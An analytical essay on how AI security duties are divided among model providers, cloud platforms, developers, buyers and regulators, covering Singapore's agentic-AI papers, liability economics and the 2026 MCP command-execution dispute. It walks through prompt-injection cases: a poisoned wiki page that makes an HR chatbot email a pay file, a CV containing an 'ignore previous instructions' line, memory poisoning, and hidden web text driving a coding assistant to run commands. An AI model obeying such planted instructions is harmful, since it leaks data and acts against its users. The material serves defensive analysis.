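# Shared responsibility for AI security among builders, buyers and regulators

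## Who builds, sells and uses AI systems, and how they can be attacked

Shared responsibility for AI security means dividing the work of protecting an AI system against attack among the organisations that make, sell, use and oversee it. This matters because hardly any organisation builds all of the AI it uses. One company trains the model, a second runs it on its computers, a third turns it into a product, and the customer then connects that product to its own files and mailboxes. An attacker needs a weakness in only one of these places. After an attack, someone has to notice the breach, fix the weakness and bear the loss. If the parties haven't agreed in advance who is responsible for each task, each can reasonably argue that it was someone else's job.

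The idea of shared responsibility comes from cloud computing, where suppliers of computing power over the internet have long published how they divide security duties with their customers. It fits AI less well because of how AI systems work and how people attack them.

### The parties behind one chatbot

Even an ordinary AI product, such as a company chatbot that answers staff questions about expenses or laptop setup, involves most of the parties that build, sell and use AI systems. The chatbot's answers come from a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The model provider trains the model and sells access to it. A cloud platform, such as Microsoft's Azure Foundry or Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder, supplies the computers and often the tools for assembling the chatbot. An application developer builds the chatbot itself. The developer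 writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any question), connects the model to a search over company documents, and decides which tools the chatbot can use, such as an email account. A chatbot that plans steps and acts through such tools is called an AI agent.

All three companies are builders. The buyer, which laws often call the deployer, is the organisation that acquires and deploys the chatbot. Its employees are the end users. Testers and regulators are outside the supply chain. Testers attack the system with permission, a practice known as red teaming, or check a builder's security claims so that others can rely on them. Regulators make the rules and penalise those who break them.

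One company can fill several of these roles, as the European standards body ETSI notes in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A bank whose own staff build its chatbot is both application developer and buyer. Roles can also change after the sale. A deployer that fine-tunes a model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own data, becomes a developer too, according to the US telecommunications agency NTIA in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). NTIA had collected public comments on where accountability should sit and found good reasons for placing it with developers and for placing it with deployers. Developers have privileged knowledge of the model, while deployers know the setting, and the actual harm depends heavily on the setting. NTIA concluded that builders should tell buyers what uses they intended, and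 that buyers should report back what the system did in practice.

*Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper published in Singapore in 2025, gives an example of an attack through a company's HR chatbot, which answers questions from the internal wiki. An attacker edits a harmless-looking page on laptop setup, adding hidden text that tells the chatbot to export last month's pay file and email it to an outside address when someone asks about payroll. Later, an employee asks how to check a payslip from a laptop. The chatbot fetches the page, follows the hidden instructions and sends the file. No firewall raises an alarm, because the chatbot uses a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

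The same paper assigns model security to the company that trains the model and infrastructure security to the company that supplies the platform. The company that uses the agent is responsible for the data the agent takes in and the privileges it has. The split below applies this to the payroll case and adds the remaining parties.

| Party | What it controls | What lies outside its reach |
|---|---|---|
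| Model provider | How readily the model obeys instructions buried in a document | The wiki, the pay file, the email account |
| Cloud platform | The machines and the tools for running agents | What the developer and buyer allow the chatbot to do |
| Application developer | The system prompt, the choice of tools, any rule that a person must approve outgoing email | The model's training; who edits the buyer's wiki |
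| Buyer | Who can edit the wiki, and whether the chatbot can open the pay file | The inside of the model |
| End user | The wording of the question | The hidden text, which the employee never sees |
| Tester | Whether a friendly attacker tries this trick first | Repairs, and anything that changes after the test |
| Regulator | Rules and penalties | The daily running of the system |

The Singapore paper stresses that no single party can guarantee the security of the whole system, but some were better placed than others to prevent the theft. A chatbot that explains laptop setup has no need to open the pay file and little need to write to strangers, so the easiest fix was for the developer and the buyer to limit its access. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, passes on a rule that would have stopped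 the theft. While a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Someone who edits a wiki page about laptops normally has no right to see the salary data, so the chatbot should have no access to it while reading that page.

### Attacks, leaks and plain mistakes

AI security risk is the chance that someone will turn an AI system, or part of it, against the people who run or rely on it. ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. Much of cybersecurity applies to AI systems, but some attacks are specific to AI.

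The payroll theft was a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI system reads so that the system follows them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something it will later process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat.

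ETSI reserves the term "data poisoning" for malicious data introduced into training datasets, though people also call a wiki page "poisoned". The HR chatbot's model was not trained on the laptop page, so deleting the page would end the attack. If a model's training data is poisoned, every buyer gets the fault and none of them can delete it. Many assistants now also keep notes from one conversation to the next, which makes an intermediate kind of attack possible. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that an attacker can plant a false fact or instruction in those notes, and the assistant may act on it weeks later in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. So far, mainly researchers have demonstrated this.

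Data can leak without an attacker. An employee can paste personal data or a password into a chatbot, and the system may later show it to someone else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes this as a typical case in the 2026 ranking of AI application risks by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit.

Attackers can also compromise the parts of a chatbot that neither its developer nor its buyer made, such as models, code libraries and connectors to other software. The security firm OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Among the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which usually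 means harmful instructions in a tool's description, and 16% ran code during installation or import, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss much of the prompt injection and tool poisoning.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that give software access to other software. An agent needs them for every service it uses, so a thief who steals an agent's token can do whatever the agent could do, without having to fool a model. Developers sometimes make the theft easy by writing a key into the system prompt, where a well-chosen question may reveal it. OWASP's list includes the exposure of hidden context, such as the system prompt.

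If the HR chatbot tells an employee the wrong payday, nobody has attacked anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the classification of attacks by the US standards institute NIST, excludes flaws such as inaccuracy. The distinction is useful because an error calls for better answers, while an attack calls for defence against someone who will try again. It is less clear for agents. OWASP includes misinformation in its ten risks because other software may act on a wrong output before any person reads it. It ranks "excessive agency" third, defined as a system having more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. Excess permissions can cause damage whether a criminal exploits them or the agent misunderstands its task. An agent that enters a stranger's computer by mistake is even harder to classify, because the stranger has suffered an intrusion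 with no attacker behind it.

Prompt injection tops OWASP's list for the third year running, though it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight in the ranking, and data from 6,639 real incidents carried the rest. OWASP's explanation is that organisations work so hard to block injection that few clear cases reach the public databases. This may well be right, but incident counts would look the same if attackers still had easier ways in.

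### How the cloud divides the work

A company that moves its files to a cloud supplier's machines no longer guards the building where they are stored, but it still decides who can open them. This split led to the shared responsibility model, a published division of security duties between a supplier and its customers. In Amazon's version, the supplier secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there.

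How a cloud supplier and its customer divide security work depends on what the customer rents. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), distinguishes three cases. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents servers, storage and networks. The supplier protects the physical machines and keeps customers apart from one another, while the customer looks after the operating system, the network rules and its applications. With platform as a service, the supplier also looks after the operating system and the platform software, while the customer secures its own code and configures the service properly. With software as a service, such as web-based email, the supplier secures the application as well, but the customer must still manage accounts and access and protect its data.

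Cloud customers have often misunderstood which security duties are theirs, even though the division is published and has been fairly stable. Dave Vellante and Krista Case recall in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that early adopters often thought Amazon would safeguard anything they put in its cloud. In 2024 the NSA was still warning that customers overestimate what the supplier covers. Cloud services carry out a customer's commands without anyone at the supplier checking them, and in the NSA's view it is not the supplier's job to detect an attacker who exploits a customer's mistake.

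### Where AI strains the cloud model

The way cloud services divide security responsibilities doesn't quite work for the HR chatbot, because no supplier can fully secure its side against prompt injection. The chatbot looks like software as a service, where the buyer is responsible for access and data and the supplier secures the rest.

David C explains why by comparing language models with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a single sequence of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into using its privileges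 for them, and thinks there is a good chance that the flaw will never be properly fixed.

Newer models resist attacks far better. By one measure, attacks carried over from a public contest of human attackers succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). The team then set groups of cooperating AI agents to search for new attacks, and these succeeded even against models that had looked robust. Resistance fell as the attacking agents became more capable. The test is somewhat artificial, since the researchers switched off Gemini's protections outside the model and the attackers only had to trigger an irrelevant tool, not cause real damage. But it is a fair test of whether a buyer can rely on the model alone, and it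 shows that a buyer cannot.

Training a model on more attacks does not reliably make it safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH retrained two versions of a small model, each on the output of a different automated attack tool. The tool that had found more working attacks, 7,132 against 4,282, produced the less secure version. At worst, unfamiliar attacks hijacked that version in 47.5% of the test tasks, against 27.5% for the other. The researchers suspect that many of the 7,132 attacks were the same trick in different words. The experiment used only 40 test tasks, all chosen for being hard, but the pattern held in three of four set-ups. A vendor's statement that it trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

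Builders can reduce the risk that a model is fooled but cannot remove it, and the remaining risk falls on whoever decides what the agent may access. OWASP's project leads advise developers to build the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the list, its founder Steve Wilson asks for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. This advice is sound, but it leaves the buyer to contain a weakness in a component it did not make and usually cannot inspect.

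Breaches are also harder to investigate because the same input can lead an agent to different actions, partly because models pick their words with some randomness and partly because the agent carries over memory from earlier work. According to *Securing Agentic AI*, this makes it difficult to replay an attack, confirm that a patch works, or show a customer or regulator that one took due care. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. When a buyer purchases finished software, the supplier largely decides whether such logs exist.

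AI products also change after the sale. If a buyer tests the HR chatbot in March and the model provider replaces the model in June, the test results describe a product no longer in use. Cloud suppliers also update their services, and NSA warns that an update can weaken security, but a new model can change how the chatbot responds to every document it reads. The Singapore paper notes that a security assessment can go out of date within days, far faster than certification schemes move. According to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, under ETSI's standard organisations should treat a major update as a significant change and reassess their security, which a buyer can do only if it knows about the update.

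Finally, agents act across suppliers. Vellante and Case write that the cloud divided responsibility by layer, whereas agents spread authority over a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. A question to the HR chatbot may pass through one company's model, another's document search and a third's email service, and the pay file can leak even if each of them works as designed. Vellante and Case want any new model of responsibility to settle who can act, who can stop the agent, who can prove what happened and who pays. Several bodies have since drawn up divisions of duty for AI, and *Securing Agentic AI* favours adapting the one used for the cloud. These schemes all assume that the parties can identify one another. OX Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on their publishers' own infrastructure, where a buyer cannot verify the code, and it could trace a source owner for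 only 70% of them.

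## Singapore's argument for collective responsibility

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, which leads the country's defence against cyberattacks, has argued for shared responsibility in two discussion papers. It wrote the first, *Securing AI: A Collective Responsibility*, with Resaro, a Singapore company that tests AI systems, and published it in October 2024. The payroll theft comes from the second, *Securing Agentic AI*, which it wrote with the research organisation FAR.AI and published on 24 October 2025.

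The 2024 paper mostly sets out a programme of work. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's summary, *Discussion Paper on Securing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), attacks on AI will make people trust it less and so benefit less from it. The agency and Resaro therefore want governments, industry, experts and academics to work on practical governance frameworks, technical tools, research into new threats, and training for specialists. Puthucheary's speech at the launch, *Keynote Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the SICW High Level Panel* (2024), gives a better reason for acting together. If a key part of the infrastructure behind AI fails, many companies lose their models and tools at once, wherever they are. A company has little reason to consider the others' losses when deciding how much to spend on its own security.

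The 2025 paper makes a more definite argument, based on how companies obtain agents. A company that trained its own model and wrote all the software around it would control the security of the whole system, but few have the staff or computing power to do this. Most get a model from one supplier and the tools for building agents from another. Different companies therefore control the parts that determine whether an agent is secure, so no single party can guarantee the security of the system.

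Scattered control means that several parties have to do some of the security work, but it doesn't settle who should answer for a failure. Even a company that built everything itself couldn't guarantee security, since the agency and FAR.AI accept that no known defence rules out prompt injection. A party that can't guarantee an outcome may still be the right one to pay for a failure. An airline can't promise that its planes will never crash, yet it pays compensation when one does. The agency and FAR.AI acknowledge that responsibility is "still unclear" between developers, deployers and vendors, and they look for a model in safety-critical industries as well as in the cloud.

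### Duties for twelve groups

The agency and FAR.AI assign duties to twelve groups in a table in *Securing Agentic AI*, with one set for AI in general and another for agents. Model developers should protect their training data and, for agents, document the limits of what the model can safely do alone. Vendors should tell buyers about the risks in an agent's workflow. Buyers should ask vendors how autonomous the agent is, and write audit trails, human oversight and "clear liability structures" into their contracts. A company that builds its own agents should restrict their tools and network access. End users should give clear instructions and read approval requests carefully before approving them. Regulators should require audit trails and penalise harmful actions by agents. The other six groups are security teams, security firms, assurance providers, researchers, standards bodies and policymakers.

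Some of these duties complement each other. For example, the vendor's duty to disclose matches the buyer's duty to ask, so a buyer who asks can hold the vendor to its duty. Responsibility for monitoring is less clear because it appears in the rows for model developers, in-house developers, security teams and security firms. If the HR chatbot emails the pay file to a stranger, it is hard to tell from the table which of them should have detected it.

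One sentence before the table is more useful than the table itself. In it, the agency and FAR.AI tell organisations to distinguish the controls they can enforce themselves, those they must delegate to others, and those they can only verify, for instance through an audit or red teaming. They don't work out an example, but in the payroll case, the buyer of the HR chatbot might sort its controls like this.

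| Control | Kind | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the chatbot out of the pay file | Enforce | Change the file's permissions |
| Limiting who can edit the wiki | Enforce | Change the wiki's settings |
| Making a person approve outgoing email | Delegate | Put it in the contract with the application developer |
| Keeping poisoned data out of the model's training | Verify | Read an auditor's report, if one exists |
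| Making the model resist hidden instructions | Verify | Pay testers to attack the chatbot |

Delegation nearly always involves some verification. For example, a buyer that delegates the approval step still has to check that the developer built it. The two differ in how much leverage the buyer has. A buyer can give its developer an order, but the provider of a model used by thousands of companies is unlikely to change its training for one of them, so the buyer can only look at the evidence and decide whether to go ahead.

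The same control also falls into a different category depending on the party. For training data, the model provider enforces the control and the buyer verifies it. If every party to a product listed its controls by category and they compared lists, they would see which controls nobody enforces and find those gaps before an attacker did. Verification remains the weakest of the three categories, because agents behave differently from run to run and a test can go out of date within days.

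### The addendum on agents

Discussion papers are not binding and give engineers little to act on. The agency's practical advice is in its guidelines on securing AI, published with the 2024 paper and addressed to system owners, the organisations responsible for running a system. After a public consultation from 22 October to 31 December 2025, the agency released an addendum on agents on 17 June 2026. The addendum is also voluntary, according to *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

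System owners already had advice to start with a risk assessment and consider security throughout a system's life. For agents, the addendum also advises them to rate how much the agent does without a person, list the risks of each of its capabilities, and model the threats to it. For threat modeling, the agency recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through the system to see what it can reach. In the payroll case, the system owner would mark the wiki as untrusted because many people can edit it, then follow its text into the model and on to the email tool, which can send messages outside the company. The owner can then put a check on that path without guessing what an attacker would write.

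An organisation that buys a finished agent as an online service can trace little of its workflow, because the vendor runs it. Rajah & Tann Asia thinks the exercise still helps such a buyer raise specific concerns with the vendor, ask for fixes and find out which controls already exist. This is more useful than just asking whether the agent is secure, but the addendum doesn't require the vendor to answer. The firm adds that an agreed way of sharing responsibility for AI security, perhaps like the one for the cloud, is still being developed.

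Industry mostly liked the draft. The security company CrowdStrike strongly supported the decision to write it (*Request for Comment Response*, 2025). The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, praised the agency for keeping it voluntary, but its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) complained of vagueness and cost. The chamber asked how companies should find tainted flows without building expensive new systems, and how they should decide which data to trust, since the answer varies with industry and size. The draft also called for "adequate" human oversight to defend against attacks that overwhelm the person who approves an agent's actions. The chamber asked what counts as adequate when a decision can't be undone, and how oversight can work when agents decide so fast. On personal data, it suggested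 that the agency build on existing cybersecurity certificates rather than create new requirements.

The chamber has an obvious interest in light rules, but it asks good questions about trust and oversight. Most companies would call an internal wiki trusted data, and the payroll theft depends on that trust. The word "adequate" also gives little guidance to a company whose agent sends four hundred emails a day with one person approving them. The chamber's preference for existing certificates is less convincing, because a certificate designed for ordinary software may not cover whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a document.

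### Who takes care when someone else might

The agency and its co-authors ask everyone to cooperate, but they spend less time on why a company would do its share if it could leave the work to others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* examines this problem for computer systems. Reliability is a public good, so everyone who depends on a system benefits from it, whoever did the work. How much work people do depends on how their efforts combine, which Varian illustrates with a city behind a wall.

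If the strength of a city's wall depends on everyone's total work, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the building and the rest free ride. The wall always ends up weaker than would be best for the city as a whole, and sometimes someone else could have built it more cheaply but had less to lose. The result is the same if the city has several walls and only the highest counts. If the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, the least motivated builder determines how safe the city is.

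AI products contain both patterns. An attacker who wants the pay file has to get past the model, the developer's rules and the buyer's permissions, so each party can hope that another will stop the attack. A stolen access token is closer to the second pattern, since one careless holder is enough to let an attacker in. Varian finds that adding more parties makes a system more reliable in the first pattern and less reliable in the second, which is a reason to worry about agents with dozens of connectors. When efforts add up, a party that moves first can sometimes do nothing and leave the others to make up for it, and model providers usually move before their customers.

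A small example shows how much depends on who pays. Suppose that a breach of the HR chatbot would cost 1,000 and has a 40% chance of happening, an expected loss of 400. The builder can take a precaution that costs 40, and the buyer can take one that costs 60. Either precaution alone cuts the chance of a breach to 20%, and both together cut it to 10%. If both act, they spend 100 and expect to lose another 100, and this total of 200 is the lowest they can reach. The table gives the expected cost under five rules for who pays after a breach.

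| Rule | Who takes precautions | Builder's cost | Buyer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer bears every loss | Buyer only | 0 | 260 | 260 |
| The builder covers every loss | Builder only | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| They split every loss equally | Builder only | 140 | 100 | 240 |
| The builder pays only if it skipped its precaution | Both | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| The builder pays unless the buyer skipped its precaution | Both | 140 | 60 | 200 |

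When the buyer bears every loss, the builder gains nothing by spending 40 on its precaution, so it doesn't. When the builder bears every loss, the buyer likewise doesn't spend its 60. An equal split gives the buyer too little reason to act. Once the builder has taken its precaution, the buyer's would cost 60 and reduce the expected loss by another 100, but the buyer would gain only 50 of that. The buyer's precaution is worthwhile to it only if it bears at least 60% of the loss, and the builder's only if it bears at least 40%. Only a split of exactly 60 to 40 meets both conditions, and each party then just breaks even on its precaution.

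Under the fourth rule, the builder can spend 40 or expect to pay at least 200, so it spends 40. The buyer then knows that any remaining loss will be its own, so it spends 60 to save 100. Lawyers call this a negligence rule. A court sets a level of due care, and a party that fell short of it pays. Varian credits the result to John Brown, who established it in 1973, and to Steven Shavell's 1987 book on the economics of accident law. He adds that the rule works however the two efforts combine. In the example, if neither precaution did any good without the other, and both together still cut the chance to 10%, nobody would act under either of the first two rules and the total would be 400. Both would still act under the negligence rule, and the total would be 200.

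The fifth rule works as well as the fourth, but the builder pays 140 instead of 40. Economic analysis can therefore identify rules that keep both sides careful, but it doesn't determine who should bear the loss that remains when both have been careful. That depends on fairness and bargaining power, and some of the loss will show up in the price.

### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

Without a rule, the parties may not solve this themselves, because the buyer can't see whether the builder took the precaution. If the buyer could see this, it should be happy to pay for the precaution even if it bears every loss, since the precaution costs the builder 40 and would save the buyer 100.

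In a 1970 article on used cars, George Akerlof described what happens to a market when only sellers know the quality of the goods. Anderson and Moore apply the idea to security in *The Economics of Information Security*. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Half are good cars worth $2,000 and half are "lemons" worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. The price can't settle at the average of $1,500, because nobody would sell a good car for that. The good cars leave the market and the price falls close to $1,000. Devos, Van Landeghem and Deschoolmeester note in their summary of Akerlof's argument that in the worst case the market disappears.

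Security works in much the same way. A careful builder has to charge 40 more than a careless one, and buyers who can't tell them apart won't pay the difference. A buyer can hire an expert, but Shostack, in an old essay on software liability, points out that taking twenty used cars to a mechanic is expensive, and that the mechanic may see a bad car as a chance to earn money from repairs.

The negligence rule has the same weakness, because after a breach someone has to establish whether the builder took its precaution. The rule can still work even if the proof is imperfect. In the example, a builder that skips its precaution expects to pay 200 if every skip is detected, so it will still spend the 40 as long as more than one skip in five is detected. A contract that limits the builder's payments can also remove its incentive to take the precaution. If the builder never has to pay more than 200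 for a breach that costs 1,000, taking the precaution is no longer cheaper than skipping it.

The agency and FAR.AI treat verification, the third kind of control, as a fallback for organisations that can neither enforce nor delegate. But logs, audits and tests also determine whether a careless builder ever has to pay, and so whether the builder is careful in the first place. Singapore was already working on such evidence when the 2025 paper came out, through a pilot in which companies had outside specialists test their AI products.

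### The problem of many hands

A harsher criticism of collective responsibility is that it gives everyone an excuse. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find one who is responsible for the result. For a 2023 article on accountability in the AI supply chain, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often didn't think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer. Because AI products consist of ready-made modules, each engineer could easily believe that a possible harm was the responsibility of someone earlier or later in the chain. The sample was small and the interviews covered responsible AI in general, but engineers who think this way about harm in general are unlikely to think differently about a hidden instruction in a wiki page.

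Singapore's approach could make this worse by adding more responsible parties. AI Singapore's *Responsibility for AI* (2026) describes a roundtable where participants from industry, government and academia discussed which new groups should carry responsibility and named end users, because their prompts trigger the AI's actions. The 2025 paper also says end users should watch for anomalies and deceptive behaviour. In the payroll case, the end user is an employee who asked how to check a payslip. If responsibility spreads that far, some of it will fall on people who could have done nothing to prevent the theft, and the companies that could have prevented it will have one more party to blame.

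The AI supply chain already involves many parties, whether or not a paper describes how they share responsibility. A buyer and a vendor who have agreed who revokes a stolen token have fewer excuses than two who never discussed it. For this reason, some frameworks name one accountable party for each duty, even where several do the work. The agency and FAR.AI apply the same idea on a smaller scale when they recommend a human "owner of record" for every agent.

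A party's responsibility also doesn't shrink as more people share it. Under the negligence rule in the example, a builder that skipped its precaution pays the entire 1,000, even though the table lists twelve groups.

Singapore assigns responsibility to specific parties when the stakes are high. In May 2026 the agency wrote to the boards and senior executives of all owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services. It told them to review their security urgently because of threats from AI, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026). The minister Tan Kiat How told parliament that boards and chief executives should handle this themselves and not hand it down to their IT teams. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* explains that a regulated provider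 of an essential service in Singapore remains accountable when it outsources its computing.

Widder and Nafus's findings count against the two discussion papers, which list duties without specifying what happens to a party that neglects them. The findings count less against Singapore's practice, and hardly at all against dividing duties as such. But Singapore usually names the system's operator as responsible, which invites the opposite complaint, that too much responsibility falls on one party.

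### Moving the burden to producers

Supporters of "secure by design" think buyers already bear too much responsibility for security. In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in other countries argued that software makers should take ownership of their customers' security, ship products with safe settings switched on, and stop relying on customers to find and close security gaps. The same year, the British and American cyber agencies applied the idea to AI in their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which ask providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Singapore also endorsed that document, as Puthucheary mentioned in the 2024 speech. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's own *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) also says AI should be secure by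 design and secure by default, but it gives this advice to system owners.

The case for producers is stronger than the example suggests, because a builder usually sells to many buyers. If a one-off piece of engineering protects a hundred customers, it costs the builder 40 in total, while the customers' own precautions cost 6,000 between them. But if the buyers bear every loss, the builder has no reason to spend the 40.

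The economic principle that the party able to avoid a harm most cheaply should pay for all of it supports the same conclusion. In the example this party is the builder, and making it cover every loss gives a total cost of 240, against 260 when the buyer bears everything. Varian warns, following Shavell, that the principle is correct only in rather special circumstances, such as when efforts add up. Here the total is 40 above the best result, because a buyer with full cover stops being careful. Making the builder pay is still the better choice if nobody can find out whether it skipped its precaution, since the negligence rule then fails and the buyer bears every loss. The case for making producers pay regardless of fault therefore grows stronger as the evidence gets worse.

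At least for now, builders can't always make the buyer's care unnecessary. Once the builder has cut the chance of a breach to 20%, the 60 the buyer spends on care still saves 100. That spending would stop being worthwhile only if the builder could get the chance below 12%. Builders can do that for many ordinary software flaws, and should then carry almost all of the burden. They can't yet promise it for prompt injection, so the buyer's limits on what an agent can reach are still worth paying for.

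The builder can make those limits much cheaper, however, and has a reason to if it must pay for breaches. It can ship the HR chatbot with outgoing email switched off, no access to files until someone grants it, and logging enabled from the first day. The buyer's precaution might then cost 10 instead of 60. But the builder can't know that this company keeps its pay file in the same folder as the laptop guide.

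## The dispute over command execution in the Model Context Protocol

In 2026 a practical dispute arose over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) about whether producers should remove a hazard or leave their customers to manage it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, Anthropic still maintains the reference software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build on MCP. OX Security, the firm that surveyed MCP servers, believes these kits contain a dangerous design flaw, but Anthropic considers the behaviour it objects to part of the design.

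### How a setting becomes a command

An MCP server is a small program that gives an AI application access to a tool, such as a calendar. Some servers run on the same machine as the application, which has to start them using a launch command stored in its configuration. The SDK passes that command to the operating system. This way of connecting is called STDIO, after the standard input and output channels the two programs use to exchange text.

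The SDK runs the command without first checking that it will start an MCP server. If it starts something else, the application reports an error, but only after the command has run. This is harmless if the developer wrote the command but dangerous if a stranger can change it. Suppose the HR chatbot had a settings page for adding connectors that accepted any launch command. Anyone who could reach the page could then run programs on the company's server, with access to whatever files and keys the chatbot uses. OX Security's technical account, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, itself labels a fixed command as the intended use and a user-supplied one as bad practice. The dispute is over who should prevent the bad practice.

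### From the first report to the disclosure

OX came across the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers first blamed an adapter from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's SDK. They contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected. Nine days after that first contact, Anthropic changed its security guidance to tell developers to use STDIO adapters with caution, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. It did not change the code. The researchers said the change "didn't fix anything", while Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, called it a meaningful step, though he doubts that guidance is enough.

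OX then made more than 30 separate disclosures to the makers of individual products and published its findings on 15 April. The main statement, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, lists ten CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities), all for products built on MCP. Three of the products had a patch, and one had added a warning. OX had reported the other six, but they had no fix. One of the six was Windsurf, a coding tool in which hidden text on a web page could make the AI assistant change its own configuration and run a command without the developer clicking anything.

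Some makers were slow to respond. OX wrote to the makers of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, on 11 January and got its first direct acknowledgement 66 days later. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists Anthropic, LangChain, Amazon, NVIDIA and the makers of several coding tools as having rejected the report. They argued variously that the product exists to let users run code, that developers must secure what they build on a transport layer, or that the code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. OX accepts the point about sandboxes but notes that an attacker could still steal computing power.

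### Anthropic's words and OX's paraphrase

Many reports say Anthropic called STDIO a secure default and said developers are responsible for sanitising input (making it safe before use), but that wording is OX's paraphrase. VentureBeat, which got no reply from Anthropic, wrote in May that "expected" was the only word the company had explicitly put on the record.

The longer quotations available come from Anthropic's replies to OX. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post by a critic of Anthropic who promotes a competing product, quotes the company as saying that "this design does represent a secure default", so that half of the paraphrase is accurate. ITPro quotes another reply, in which Anthropic denied that this was a valid vulnerability because the file change needs "explicit user permission". This makes sense for a coding tool, where a developer can refuse an edit. It doesn't cover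 a web server whose settings page a stranger has reached, because the stranger is then the user who gives permission.

OX paraphrases Anthropic as holding developers responsible for security, but the closest direct quotation comes from LangChain, which told OX that the application's author must validate and sanitise untrusted input. OX's paraphrase is probably fair, since ITPro reports that Anthropic's updated policy also made developers responsible for securing their code. Others have given the fullest defence of Anthropic's position.

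### How many systems were exposed

OX's figure of 150 million downloads is roughly the sum for three packages. According to flyingpenguin's post, Anthropic's Python SDK has 73 million, LiteLLM, which connects applications to many different models, has 57 million, and FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, has 22 million. The last two depend on the first, so a single installation can count twice. Automated builds also download the same package repeatedly. Most importantly, an attack is only possible if someone outside the company can change the launch command, and download counts don't measure that.

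The figure of about 7,000 servers is closer to a count, since OX found 7,374 of them through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. VentureBeat describes these as servers on public addresses with STDIO active, which doesn't prove that a stranger could run commands on each one. OX did run commands on six live platforms with paying customers.

The figure of 200,000 instances is an extrapolation from the visible servers and implies about 26 unseen instances for each one that OX found. Machines that Shodan can't see are often behind a company firewall and harder for a stranger to reach. OX originally wrote "up to 200,000", but the "up to" soon disappeared. bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* refers to more than 200,000 public servers, and OX's own guide for executives, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, refers to "200K+ exposed servers".

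Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, thinks OX's headline makes a fairly narrow finding sound broader than it is. OX also sells software that detects this pattern, so it benefits from high estimates. Still, its case rests mainly on the six platforms and the faults it found in one product after another, neither of which depends on those estimates.

### Would one change have protected everyone?

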